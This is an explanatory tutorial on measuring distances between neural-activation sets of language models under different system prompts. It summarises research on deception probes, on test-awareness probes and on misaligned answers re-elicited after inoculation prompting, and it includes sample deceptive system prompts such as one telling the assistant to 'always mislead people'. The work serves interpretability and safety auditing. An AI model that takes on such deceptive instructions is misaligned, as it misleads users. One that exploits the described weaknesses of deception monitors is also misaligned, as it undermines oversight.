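# Measuring the distance between sets of neural activations under different prompts

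## What it means to measure the distance between two sets of activations

A large language model converts the text it receives into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and transforms them step by step until it can predict the next piece of text. Anyone who has the model's weights can record these vectors. Researchers often record them under two different instructions and calculate the distance between the two sets. This distance measures how much the change of instruction altered the model's internal processing, which may or may not show in its answers.

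Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 factual questions under the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a user's message) "You are a helpful assistant" and records one vector of activations per question. The researcher then asks the same questions under "You are a deceptive assistant" and records another 100 vectors. There is no single answer to how far apart the two sets are, because distance can be defined in several ways and because the 100 questions are only a sample of those the researcher could have used.

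### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model gives each token a starting vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them. The vector at any point is therefore the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this path through the layers as a residual stream. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, so the vector at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt.

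An activation, also called a hidden state, is the vector at one layer and one token position. It has d coordinates, where d is the model's width. Elhage and colleagues give widths from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a prompt of 50 tokens produces 1,600 activations of 4,096 numbers each. Every distance between two sets is computed for one choice of layer and position.

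Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. A sensible distance should therefore stay the same under rotation, as Euclidean distance and the angle between two vectors both do.

Some newer models complicate the definition of an activation. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four parallel residual streams, so each token position has four vectors at every layer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. A researcher studying such a model must first decide whether to treat the activation as, for example, the four vectors concatenated or the weighted combination that the next layer takes as input.

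### The data as two matrices

A prompt condition is one version of the instruction used with a set of inputs. The example has two conditions, and each produces an activation set. The researcher stacks each set into a matrix with n = 100 rows and d = 4,096 columns.

| | A: helpful prompt | B: deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | a₁ (4,096 numbers) | b₁ (4,096 numbers) |
| Question 2 | a₂ | b₂ |
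| … | … | … |
| Question 100 | a₁₀₀ | b₁₀₀ |

These sets are paired, meaning that row i of A and row i of B come from the same question, so the difference bᵢ − aᵢ shows how changing the prompt changed the activations for that question. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) uses this layout, with activations from the final token of the prompt. In unpaired sets, the rows don't correspond. For example, if 100 users wrote to a model under one prompt and 130 other users wrote to it under another, the matrices have different numbers of rows, and the order of the rows is arbitrary.

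### What people use the measurements for

One use is auditing, which means checking whether an instruction has put a model into an unusual internal state. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, had two models judge the same statements as true or false under a neutral, a truthful and a deceptive instruction. They decomposed the activations into a large set of features, averaged the features for each instruction and compared the averages layer by layer. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close together, while the deceptive one moved away. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on statements about cities, the shift was sharp around layers 10 to 15. The truthful and deceptive instructions differ from the neutral one at the same places in the sentence, so the amount of rewording alone does not explain the gap well.

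Another use is steering, in which a researcher tries to change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. The difference between the average activations under two prompts is a natural candidate for that vector.

Distances can also help predict behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on harmful advice under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This technique is meant to keep the bad behaviour from appearing without that prompt. Their 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious one. The team then tried many other prompts and measured how similar the hidden states under each were to the average hidden state from training. That similarity had a rank correlation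 of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for the similarity of the prompts' texts. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51. Kwon and colleagues stress that these correlations do not establish that the similar internal state produces the behaviour.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A person who wants a steering vector needs to know how far the average activation moved and in which direction. An auditor may want to know whether the two distributions differ in any way, including in their spread or how they cluster. Someone who compares two layers or two models usually wants to know whether both place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart.

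A toy example shows how these differ. Suppose the model has a width of 1, so each activation is a single number, and four questions have activations 0, 1, 2 and 3 under the neutral prompt. The table below shows three possible results under another prompt. The last column gives centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common score for how similar two arrangements are, where 1 means a perfect match.

| Activations under the other prompt | Movement of the average | Do the distributions differ? | Linear CKA |
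|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12, 13 | 10 | Yes | 1 |
| −1.5, 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 1, 3, 0, 2 | 0 | No | 0 |

With 10, 11, 12 and 13, every activation has moved by the same amount, so the differences between questions are unchanged. With −1.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5, the spread doubles but the average stays at 1.5, so comparing averages gives a distance of zero. The values 1, 3, 0 and 2 are the original four numbers assigned to different questions, so the two sets are identical if we ignore order. We can only see that every activation changed, by an average of 1.5 in either direction, if we compare the two values for each question.

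The choice of measure determines which of these changes a study can detect. The distance between the centroids, or mean vectors, of two activation sets detects only a shift in the average. The cosine distance between centroids detects even less. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) notes that it reflects only direction and discards magnitude and shape. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions, so it also responds to changes in spread and shape when the researcher gives it a suitable kernel, the function that scores how similar two vectors are.

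In real models, changing the prompt both moves the average activation and changes how the activations are arranged. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted a series of increasingly flexible maps from the activations under one prompt to those under another, in three language models and three vision-language models. Moving every activation by the same vector, then rotating and uniformly rescaling the whole set, accounted for much of the change. Those operations preserve the shape of the set, but the second prompt had also regrouped the inputs to suit its task. An affine map, which can stretch some directions and mix others, was the simplest that nearly reproduced the new grouping. When they substituted the mapped activations into a running model, the affine map also brought its answers closer to those under the second prompt than the simpler maps did. Measuring only the movement of the average would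 have captured a large part of the change but missed a part that affected behaviour.

### Why CKA and RSA answer a different question

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It computes the similarity between every pair of inputs within each matrix, then measures how well the two resulting tables agree. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which began in neuroscience with *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), does much the same with dissimilarities and usually correlates the two tables. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the dissimilarity table as a square with one row and one column per stimulus and zeros on the diagonal.

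For two matrices A and B with centred columns, the linear form of CKA is

CKA(A, B) = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The centring is what matters here. To centre the columns is to subtract the centroid from every row, which removes any movement of the average before the comparison starts. If B equals A plus the same vector v in every row, the centred matrices are identical and CKA is 1, however long v is.

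CKA also doesn't show whether two distributions differ. Rotating one set or scaling it uniformly normally changes its distribution but leaves CKA the same. CKA also depends on which row belongs to which input, so it can drop to 0 even when the distributions are identical, as in the toy example.

*Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that RSA's similarity tables do not change when every vector moves by the same amount if they are built from Euclidean distances, but can change if they are built from cosine similarities. RSA with cosine similarity may therefore detect a shift of the average, but it mixes the shift with every other change in the table, so it gives no usable estimate of the shift's size.

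These properties suit the purpose of CKA and RSA. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines representational similarity as a comparison of two matrices that come from the same inputs but, typically, from different models. The coordinates of two models have no common meaning, and the models may have different numbers of them. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that CKA requires the same number of samples in both matrices but allows different widths. A distance between centroids, or an MMD, requires vectors in one shared space. To compare a small model with a large one using these measures, a researcher has to compute the distance between prompts inside each model and then compare the two numbers. *Neural Networks as Paths Through the Space of Representations* (Lange,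 Kwok and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between distances among points in a given space and distances between whole representational spaces.

### When a distance is a metric

In everyday use a distance is any number that grows as things become less alike. Mathematicians reserve the word metric for a function d that meets these conditions for all x, y and z:

- d(x, y) is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when x and y are the same.
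- d(x, y) = d(y, x).
- d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y), the triangle inequality: a detour through z is never shorter than the direct route.

Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is not a metric because it gives 0 for vectors that point the same way but differ in length, and because it breaks the triangle inequality. For three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from the first to the last is 1, but the two steps through the middle vector add up to only 0.59. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (Schubert, 2021) gives two replacements that satisfy the inequality, which are the angle between the vectors and the Euclidean distance between them after scaling both to length 1.

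Squaring a distance can also break the triangle inequality. Schubert uses the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, where the squared distance from end to end is 4 but the two squared steps add up to only 2. Squared MMD, which many papers report, has this problem. Its square root is a metric if the kernel is characteristic, as Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) note in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*. A kernel is characteristic if the MMD between two different distributions is never zero. The Gaussian kernel meets this condition, but the linear kernel reduces MMD to the distance between the two means, which can be 0 for quite different distributions. The linear kernel therefore gives only a pseudometric, a function that meets the other conditions for a metric but can give 0 for two different things.

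CKA measures similarity, and 1 − CKA is not a metric. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) uses the arccosine of CKA, which is a metric.

Whether a distance satisfies the metric axioms matters very little for ranking, because taking a square root or converting a cosine to an angle leaves the order of a list of distances unchanged. It matters when someone adds distances, clusters conditions, draws them on a map or compares ratios. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so a model with four times the cosine distance of another has an angle only about twice as wide. A distance can also satisfy the axioms without being useful. Lange and colleagues give the example of a function that is 0 for equivalent representations and 1 for all others, which is a valid metric but doesn't measure how far apart different representations are.

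### The population and the sample

The 100 questions represent a larger population, such as all factual questions of a certain kind. The distance between the two distributions over that population is a fixed, unknown number, which a researcher estimates from the 100 rows. *MMD-Flagger* (2025), which applies MMD to detecting false statements by language models, defines squared MMD through expectations over two distributions and then gives a separate formula for estimating it from finite samples.

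Qiao and colleagues point out that their MMD formula gives the exact squared distance between the two observed sets of vectors, but a biased estimate of the squared distance between the populations those vectors were sampled from. The bias needs correcting if the claim is about factual questions in general, but not if it is only about these 100 questions.

The distance measured between samples can be much larger than the true distance when activations have many coordinates. Suppose two populations are identical, each of the 4,096 coordinates varies independently with a variance of 1, and a researcher draws 100 separate activations from each population. The expected squared distance between the two sample centroids is 4,096 × (1/100 + 1/100), or about 82, so the centroids will typically be about 9 units apart although the true distance is zero. With 10,000 activations in each set, the typical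 distance falls to about 0.9. An estimator's noise floor is the average distance it gives when the populations are identical, and any observed distance has to be compared with it.

Pairing, or using the same questions in both conditions, usually reduces the error in this calculation. The activation at the last token of a fixed prompt doesn't depend on randomly sampled words, so the randomness in the example comes almost entirely from the choice of questions. With pairing, an unusual batch of questions tends to shift both centroids in the same direction, and much of the error cancels in the difference between them.

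## Collecting activations so that the two sets can be compared

Changing even one word of a system prompt changes the activations at every later token, so the distance between two activation sets is almost never zero, and a nonzero distance shows very little. The researcher needs to know how much of the distance comes from the concept under study, such as deception, and how much comes from the prompt's length, its exact wording or a difference between the two sets of questions. If the researcher collects the activations in a way that mixes these sources, no metric can separate them afterwards.

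### Running the same inputs under both prompts

Suppose question i has the activation aᵢ under prompt A and bᵢ under prompt B. We can write these as

aᵢ = m + cᵢ

bᵢ = m + cᵢ + v + rᵢ

Here m is the average activation under A, cᵢ is what the content of question i adds, v is the average effect of changing the prompt, and rᵢ is the part of the prompt's effect that is specific to question i. Subtracting gives bᵢ − aᵢ = v + rᵢ, so the content term cancels. If A and B contain different questions, the distance between the centroids also includes the difference in their average content. That difference shrinks as the sets grow if both are random samples from the same pool, but not if one set is mostly about history and the other mostly about chemistry.

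Noël measured how much matching the task texts can help in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026). Noël wrapped identical task texts in prompts that described either a test or ordinary use, then calculated the vector from one set's centroid to the other's in ten small open models. The vector from a single task had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the vector from all the tasks. On another group's prompts, where the items also varied in surface form, the similarity for a single item was only 0.14.

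Unmatched sets can differ for reasons unrelated to the concept. Noël examined 400 prompts that earlier studies had used to look for awareness of being tested. The "testing" prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" prompts were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Activations from the two sets would probably differ greatly even in a model with no representation of being tested.

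Matching also affects how to split the data. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, 2026) used 653 scenarios, each written in six versions, and trained classifiers on the activations. It kept all six versions of a scenario together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a classifier could have done well on the test data by recognising scenarios it had already seen.

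The number of inputs needed depends on what is being measured. With matched inputs, a handful may be enough to determine the direction in which the average moves, but one pair is not enough to estimate a spread, and small sets have a high noise floor. A study that also measures behaviour should set some questions aside for that, as Kwon and colleagues did.

### Which token to read

Collecting activations at the last token of the prompt has two advantages. These activations can reflect the whole prompt but, as Kwon and colleagues point out, the model's answer can't yet have influenced them. If only the system prompt differs, the last token is also the same in both conditions, so a difference between tokens doesn't add to the distance.

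However, "last token" is ambiguous in a chat model. Such models wrap each message in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show who is speaking, so the last token of the question and the last token before the answer can be several positions apart. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the number of markers differs between models.

The token position at which activations are read can make a large difference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) first read activations at the template's final newline and later switched to the last word of the text itself. After the switch, the length of the vector between the two conditions rose from 2.62 to 30.30, and the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) rose from about 93% to 99.2%. The paper describes the earlier vector as essentially noise,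 which is hard to reconcile with 93% accuracy. Some of the increase may also come from the words at the new position, because the texts in the two conditions ended differently. When the system prompt changes but the question doesn't, both positions hold the same tokens across conditions, and recording activations at both is safest.

Activations from the response contain information about what the model did with the prompt. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) gave a model image captions and tested how well its activations grouped them by the similarity of the images. An average over 128 generated tokens scored 0.410, higher than any single token or an average over the prompt (0.184). *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found that vectors averaged over a whole response steered models better than vectors from its first, middle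 or last five tokens.

When the model writes its own response under each prompt, the two responses usually differ. If one is "Paris" and the other is "Lyon", the distance between their activations partly measures the difference between those words. A researcher can avoid this by feeding the model the same response under both prompts, but is then studying text that the model may not have written itself.

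Averaging activations over the prompt, often called mean pooling, makes the distance depend on length. Suppose two texts of T tokens differ only in their last token. Attention at each position uses only that token and earlier ones, so the activations before the last token are identical, and the difference between the averages is the difference at the last token divided by T. The same difference at the last token therefore produces a distance five times smaller in a text of 50 tokens than in one of 10. If the system prompts differ, including them in the average also mixes in the activations of their different words, so it is better to average over the question alone.

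No position is best for every task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looked for environmental, social and governance themes in text, the last token worked best for the environmental theme, but taking the largest value of each coordinate across tokens worked better for the other two. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) recommends setting the rule before the analysis and applying it identically to both conditions.

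### Which layers to record

A single pass through the model produces the activations at every layer, so recording them all requires only extra storage. The distance usually changes with depth. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that the normalised squared distance between prompts rose from 0.0001–0.01 in early layers to 0.1–1 at the top. We should therefore expect a large distance in a late layer for almost any pair of prompts.

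The most informative layer also depends on the behaviour. In the 28-layer model that Kwon and colleagues studied, similarity at layer 16 best predicted harmful advice, while similarity at layer 27 best predicted a habit of writing in capitals. Even for one behaviour, the best layer can be hard to identify. When Noël resampled the test items, the layer with the highest score typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%. Because the peak can move this much, a curve of scores over all layers is more trustworthy than a single peak.

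Layer numbers are also easy to misread. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the Hugging Face library returns the input embeddings as entry 0. For Llama and Qwen2 models, it returns the last layer's output after a final normalisation step, which rescales the vector. A sudden change at the last layer may come from that step.

### What preprocessing hides

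Many studies transform the activations before measuring a distance. Each transformation removes some kinds of difference.

| Preprocessing | Calculation | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| None | x | Nothing, but a few very large coordinates may dominate |
| Centring on a shared mean | x − m, with the same m for both sets | Where the sets lie relative to zero |
| Centring each set on its own mean | a − ā and b − b̄ | All movement of the average |
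| Standardising | (xⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ for each coordinate j | Differences in scale between coordinates |
| Scaling to unit length | x / ‖x‖ | Changes in a vector's length |

If a prompt changes an activation from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the Euclidean distance between the two is 5, but it is 0 after both are scaled to unit length. Subtracting the same mean from both sets leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can change cosines considerably.

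Standardising each coordinate by its standard deviation in the combined data limits how large a gap between the two sets can appear. Suppose a coordinate has standard deviation s within each of two equally large sets, and their averages are g apart. The standard deviation of the combined data is √(s² + g²/4), so the standardised gap can never exceed 2, however large g is. Computing sⱼ, the standard deviation used for scaling, from the neutral condition alone removes this limit. Standardising also makes the distance depend on the model's particular coordinates, so it no longer stays the same when both sets are rotated.

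Wang and colleagues clipped unusually large values before scaling the activations to unit length. Clipping stops a few extreme coordinates from dominating the comparison, but it would also hide a prompt effect that appears only in those coordinates.

Rounding can matter as much as any deliberate transformation. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) reports a distance-based classifier that performed near chance because it was evaluated in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. The classifier subtracted quantities in the thousands that differed by about 1, but neighbouring bfloat16 numbers of that size are 8 to 16 apart. Switching to 32-bit numbers fixed the problem. The model's weights should also have the same precision throughout a comparison. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) compressed only their three largest models to 4-bit weights, so they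 declined to attribute differences between models to size alone.

### Control prompts

Matched questions remove differences in content, but the prompts themselves still differ in many ways. Control prompts show how much distance those other differences can produce.

**Paraphrases.** Noël combined each of six descriptions of a test with each of six descriptions of ordinary use, giving 36 pairs of prompts. Vectors computed from two separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when the pair was the same, but an average of 0.37 between different pairs. Only 27% of the variance in direction was common to all the pairs. Using more tasks would have made each vector more precise, but would not have shown that the vector changes with the wording.

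These prompts described quite different situations, such as a public leaderboard and a certification exam, so closer paraphrases would probably agree better. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that the maps they fitted between prompts remained largely stable when they reworded the target prompt. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in how well deception probes worked, compared with 2.5% for the training data. The paper attributes this to the probes detecting particular kinds of deceptive intent. Sensitivity to wording could produce the same figures, and distinguishing the two explanations would require testing several paraphrased prompts for each kind of intent.

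Activations collected under a neutral prompt serve as a reference point for telling whether the honest or the deceptive prompt moved the model away from its usual state. The distance between the honest and deceptive activations doesn't show this by itself.

An irrelevant prompt of the same length controls for prompt length, which can change a measurement whatever the prompt contains. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) compared honest answers with lies told in a role-play, using a score for how many independent directions a text's activations occupy. The role-play prompts were longer. Padding the honest prompts with the repeated word "Note:" raised their score from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lies, so length accounted for about a quarter of the gap. The test used only 20 facts and one small model. Repeated filler controls only for the number of tokens, while an ordinary sentence on another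 subject also controls for the presence of a meaningful instruction.

*Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, reports tests of existing deception probes on sarcasm, translated lies and games in which the model gives only wrong answers. The probes often classified these as deceptive although the model was not trying to mislead anyone. Activations under a deceptive prompt therefore need to be compared with those under a prompt that openly asks for false answers, so that the model produces the same output for a different reason.

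### A study of truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions

In their true-or-false study, Long and colleagues combined matched inputs with a neutral prompt. They measured shifts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using statements that ranged from simple templates about cities to 4,450 varied claims of common knowledge.

| Condition | Description of the assistant | How to assess the statement |
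|---|---|---|
| Truthful | "an honest AI assistant and must always be truthful" | correctly |
| Neutral | "an AI assistant" | not specified |
| Deceptive | "a dishonest AI assistant and must always be deceptive" | incorrectly |

The instructions had the intended effect in both models. On simple affirmative statements, Llama's accuracy was 97% under the neutral and truthful prompts and 10% under the deceptive one. Whether a model follows the instructions is worth checking before measuring any distance. Mistral-7B, for which the team tested only the answers and not the activations, was still 92% accurate under the deceptive prompt, so a distance measured in that model would mostly have reflected an instruction it did not follow.

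The team read the last token before the answer at every layer and passed each activation x through a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ W f(x) + b

The columns of W are the directions, b is a constant vector, and the entries of f(x), called features, give the strength of each direction. There are far more features (16,384 per layer for Gemma and about 128,000 for Llama) than coordinates, but only a few are active for any one input. Researchers use SAEs hoping that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

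If p and q are the average feature vectors for two conditions, the team's three measures were:

- L2 (Euclidean) distance, ‖p − q‖.
- Cosine similarity, p·q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖).
- Feature overlap, the number of features active in both conditions divided by the number active in at least one. A feature counts as active if its average exceeds 0.000001.

If the two sets' average strengths on three features are (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), their L2 distance is 1.73, their cosine similarity is 0.63 and their overlap is 1/3. Overlap would count a feature as active even if it reached a strength of only 0.01 on one of the 1,496 city statements, so it gives rare features the same weight as common ones.

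In Llama, the shift between the truthful and deceptive conditions was largest at layer 16 of 32 on all three measures. In Gemma, it was largest at layer 21 of 42 according to the main text, also exactly halfway, while the appendix describes strong shifts from layer 16 to layer 32. The abstract calls the shift "early-to-mid", which fits Llama better than Gemma.

In Llama, the averages for the truthful and neutral prompts kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 and an overlap above 0.80 at every layer, even though the truthful prompt is noticeably longer. The truthful prompt is also about as long as the deceptive one, so neither length nor rewording is likely to explain the shift under the deceptive prompt.

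The deceptive prompt explicitly requests incorrect assessments, so the shift could also reflect an instruction to reverse answers, whether or not the model represents deceit. The study used one wording per condition and no irrelevant prompt. The SAEs for Llama also came from the base model, before it was trained as a chat assistant, so they may describe the chat model's activations less accurately.

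### A worked specification

The following design tests whether a deceptive system prompt moves Llama's activations further than other prompts of the same length do. Each example prompt has 11 words.

| Condition | Example system prompt |
|---|---|
| Neutral | You are an AI assistant and will now read a statement. |
| Truthful | You are a truthful AI assistant and must always inform people. |
| Deceptive | You are a deceitful AI assistant and must always mislead people. |
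| Openly wrong | You are a playful AI assistant and must always answer wrongly. |
| Irrelevant | You are a Norwegian AI assistant and must always be punctual. |

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one fixed version, 16-bit weights |
| Inputs | 400 statements about cities, half true and half false, the same in every condition |
| User message | A request to answer "True" or "False", followed by the statement |
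| Wordings | Nine per condition, all with the same number of tokens |
| Token position | Last token before the answer; last token of the statement as a check |
| Layers | All 32, before the final normalisation; layer 16 named in advance as the main result |
| Preprocessing | None; conversion to 32-bit numbers before any calculation |
| Distance | Euclidean distance from the neutral centroid, divided by the average length of the neutral activations at that layer |
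| Behaviour check | Accuracy of the answers under every wording |

The design uses nine prompts because Noël estimated that a reliable comparison between models needs about that many, under favourable assumptions. It requires 18,000 passes through the model and about 9 gigabytes of storage for each token position.

The distances between the nine neutral wordings show how much rephrasing alone changes the activations. If the deceptive prompts move the centroid no further than the irrelevant ones do, the model may be responding to any unusual description of the assistant. If they move it further than the irrelevant prompts, but in the same direction and by the same amount as the openly wrong ones, the most likely cause is the instruction to give false answers. If the deceptive shift differs from both the irrelevant and the openly wrong shifts under most of the nine wordings, that would be much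 better evidence of a change specific to deception.

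## Distances based on cosine similarity

Activations differ greatly in length from layer to layer and from model to model, which makes Euclidean distances hard to compare. Many researchers therefore use cosine distance, which ignores length:

d(x, y) = 1 − x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine distance is 1 for perpendicular vectors and 2 for opposite ones. It is defined for two vectors and can be extended to two sets in several ways. These can give quite different results on the same data, even though all are called "cosine distance".

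### Four ways to compare two sets

The table gives the distance from A = {(1, 1), (1, −1)} to B = {(1, 0), (1, 0)} under each version, and the distance from A to itself, which should be 0.

| Version | Calculation | A to B | A to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between centroids | d(ā, b̄) | 0 | 0 |
| All cross-set pairs | Average of d(aᵢ, bⱼ) over every i and j | 0.293 | 0.5 |
| Matched pairs | Average of d(aᵢ, bᵢ) | 0.293 | 0 |
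| Nearest vector | Average over A of the distance to the closest vector in B | 0.293 | 0 |

The average over all pairs puts A further from itself than from B. The two vectors in A are perpendicular, so half of the pairs within A (counting each vector's pairing with itself) have a distance of 1, while B's vectors lie midway between them. This average only becomes a distance between sets if we subtract the spread within each set:

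2 × (A to B) − (A to A) − (B to B) = 2 × 0.293 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.086

The corrected value is 0 for a set compared with itself, and it is a form of squared MMD, which the next section defines. The correction matters a lot because most of the spread in an activation set usually comes from the questions. Adding questions on more topics would raise the uncorrected distance between two prompts even if the prompts' effects stayed the same.

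The distance between centroids has the opposite weakness. It is 0 in the example because both centroids are (1, 0), although A is spread over a right angle and B isn't spread at all. It also depends on the lengths of the activations, even though cosine similarity ignores length, because longer vectors have more influence on the centroid's direction. For example, the centroid of (10, 0) and (0, 1) is (5, 0.5), which is about 6 degrees from the longer vector. Scaling every activation to length 1 before averaging gives each input equal weight.

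The matched distance measures how far a typical activation turned, but not whether the activations turned in the same direction. In the example, the matched distance is 0.293, but the centroids coincide because the two vectors moved in opposite directions. If A were {(1, 1), (1, 1)} instead, the matched distance and the distance between centroids would both be 0.293. Both distances are therefore worth reporting when the sets are paired.

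The nearest-vector version is instead suited to checking whether a reference set contains anything similar to a new input. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, used it on image features. Their predictions of neural responses in monkeys' visual cortex were worse the further the test images were from their closest training images (a rank correlation of −0.45). As a distance between sets, it has two drawbacks. It depends on which set one starts from. For example, the distance from {(1, 0)} to {(1, 0), (0, 1)} is 0, but the distance in the other direction is 0.5. It also tends to shrink as the reference set grows, because adding a vector can reduce the distance to the nearest one but never increase it.

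### Comparing the directions of two shifts

Some papers report a cosine between two difference vectors. If A is a neutral condition and B and C are two other prompts, this is the cosine between b̄ − ā and c̄ − ā. It shows whether the two prompts move the average activation in the same direction, but not how far apart any two of the sets are. The cosine can be 1 even when one shift is 50 times as long as the other. Noël's comparison of vectors from differently worded prompts, described earlier, used this kind of cosine.

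Measuring two shifts from the same neutral set can give them a high cosine similarity even when neither prompt has any effect. Suppose the neutral set and the two prompted sets are unpaired, equal in size, and drawn from the same population. Each centroid then differs from the true mean by a random error of typical length s, and in a space with many dimensions the three errors are nearly perpendicular. Both shifts contain the error in the neutral centroid ā, so their dot product is about s², while each has a squared length of about 2s². Their cosine is therefore about 0.5. Using a different half of the neutral activations for each shift avoids this problem.

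Even without a shared set, the cosine expected by chance depends on the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream of a Llama model. These vectors cluster in roughly 500–800 of the 4,096 dimensions, so the paper estimates the chance level by pairing vectors from different tokens. These cosines had a mean near 0 and a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice that of random directions in 4,096 dimensions. For shifts between prompts, a comparable baseline would be the cosines between shifts caused by irrelevant control prompts.

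### Why unrelated activations look similar

The activations of unrelated texts often have a high cosine similarity because a model's activations tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Suppose two unrelated texts have the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is (100 − 1)/101 = 0.980, so their cosine distance is only 0.020. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1 and a cosine distance of 2. Before the subtraction, the coordinate in which the texts differ made up only about 1% of each vector's squared length, so it had little effect on the cosine.

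When the shared mean m is much longer than the differences between activations, cosine distance is approximately

d(x, y) ≈ ‖δ‖² / (2‖m‖²),

where δ is the part of x − y that is perpendicular to m. In the example this gives 4/200 = 0.02. A prompt effect of a given size therefore produces only a quarter of the cosine distance in a layer whose shared mean is twice as long.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) gives two ways to measure anisotropy. One is the average cosine between randomly paired activations. The other is the length of the mean activation divided by the average length of the activations, which is 10/10.05 = 0.995 for the two vectors above. Both are near 1 when one shared direction dominates. If all the vectors have the same length, the average cosine over all pairs (including each vector with itself) equals the square of the length ratio.

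The average cosine varies widely among current models. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, used system prompts to give chat models different characters and read the activations at the last prompt token in a late layer. Random pairs had an average cosine of 0.21 in Mistral-7B, 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 in Qwen3-8B. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 for Pythia, an older open model, with little change across layers.

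*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured cosine similarity in 21 base models (models without chat training) on text in ten languages. At the layer where each model's activations for different languages overlapped most, the averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. The base version of Qwen3-8B averaged 0.99, while Sun, Lu and colleagues found 0.62 in the chat version, using other texts and another layer. A published figure for a model is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the baseline on one's own texts, at the layer and token position under study.

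Even when the average cosine is low, cosine distance may depend on only a few dimensions. For example, the vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) have a mean of zero, and the average cosine in a large sample of such vectors would be close to 0. But every individual cosine is close to 1 or −1 and depends almost entirely on the sign of the first coordinate. This happens because the variance is much larger in the first coordinate than in the second, and subtracting the mean doesn't help because it is already zero. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) makes this distinction and uses IsoScore, a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over all dimensions.

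Real models have both problems. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found high average cosines in transformers for text, speech and images, including text models that read single characters or bytes. In most of the text models, layers with a longer mean activation also had a higher average cosine, as expected if activations share an offset. GPT-2 and some of the speech models didn't show this relationship, so an offset can't fully explain the high cosines.

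### The 2021 finding of rogue dimensions

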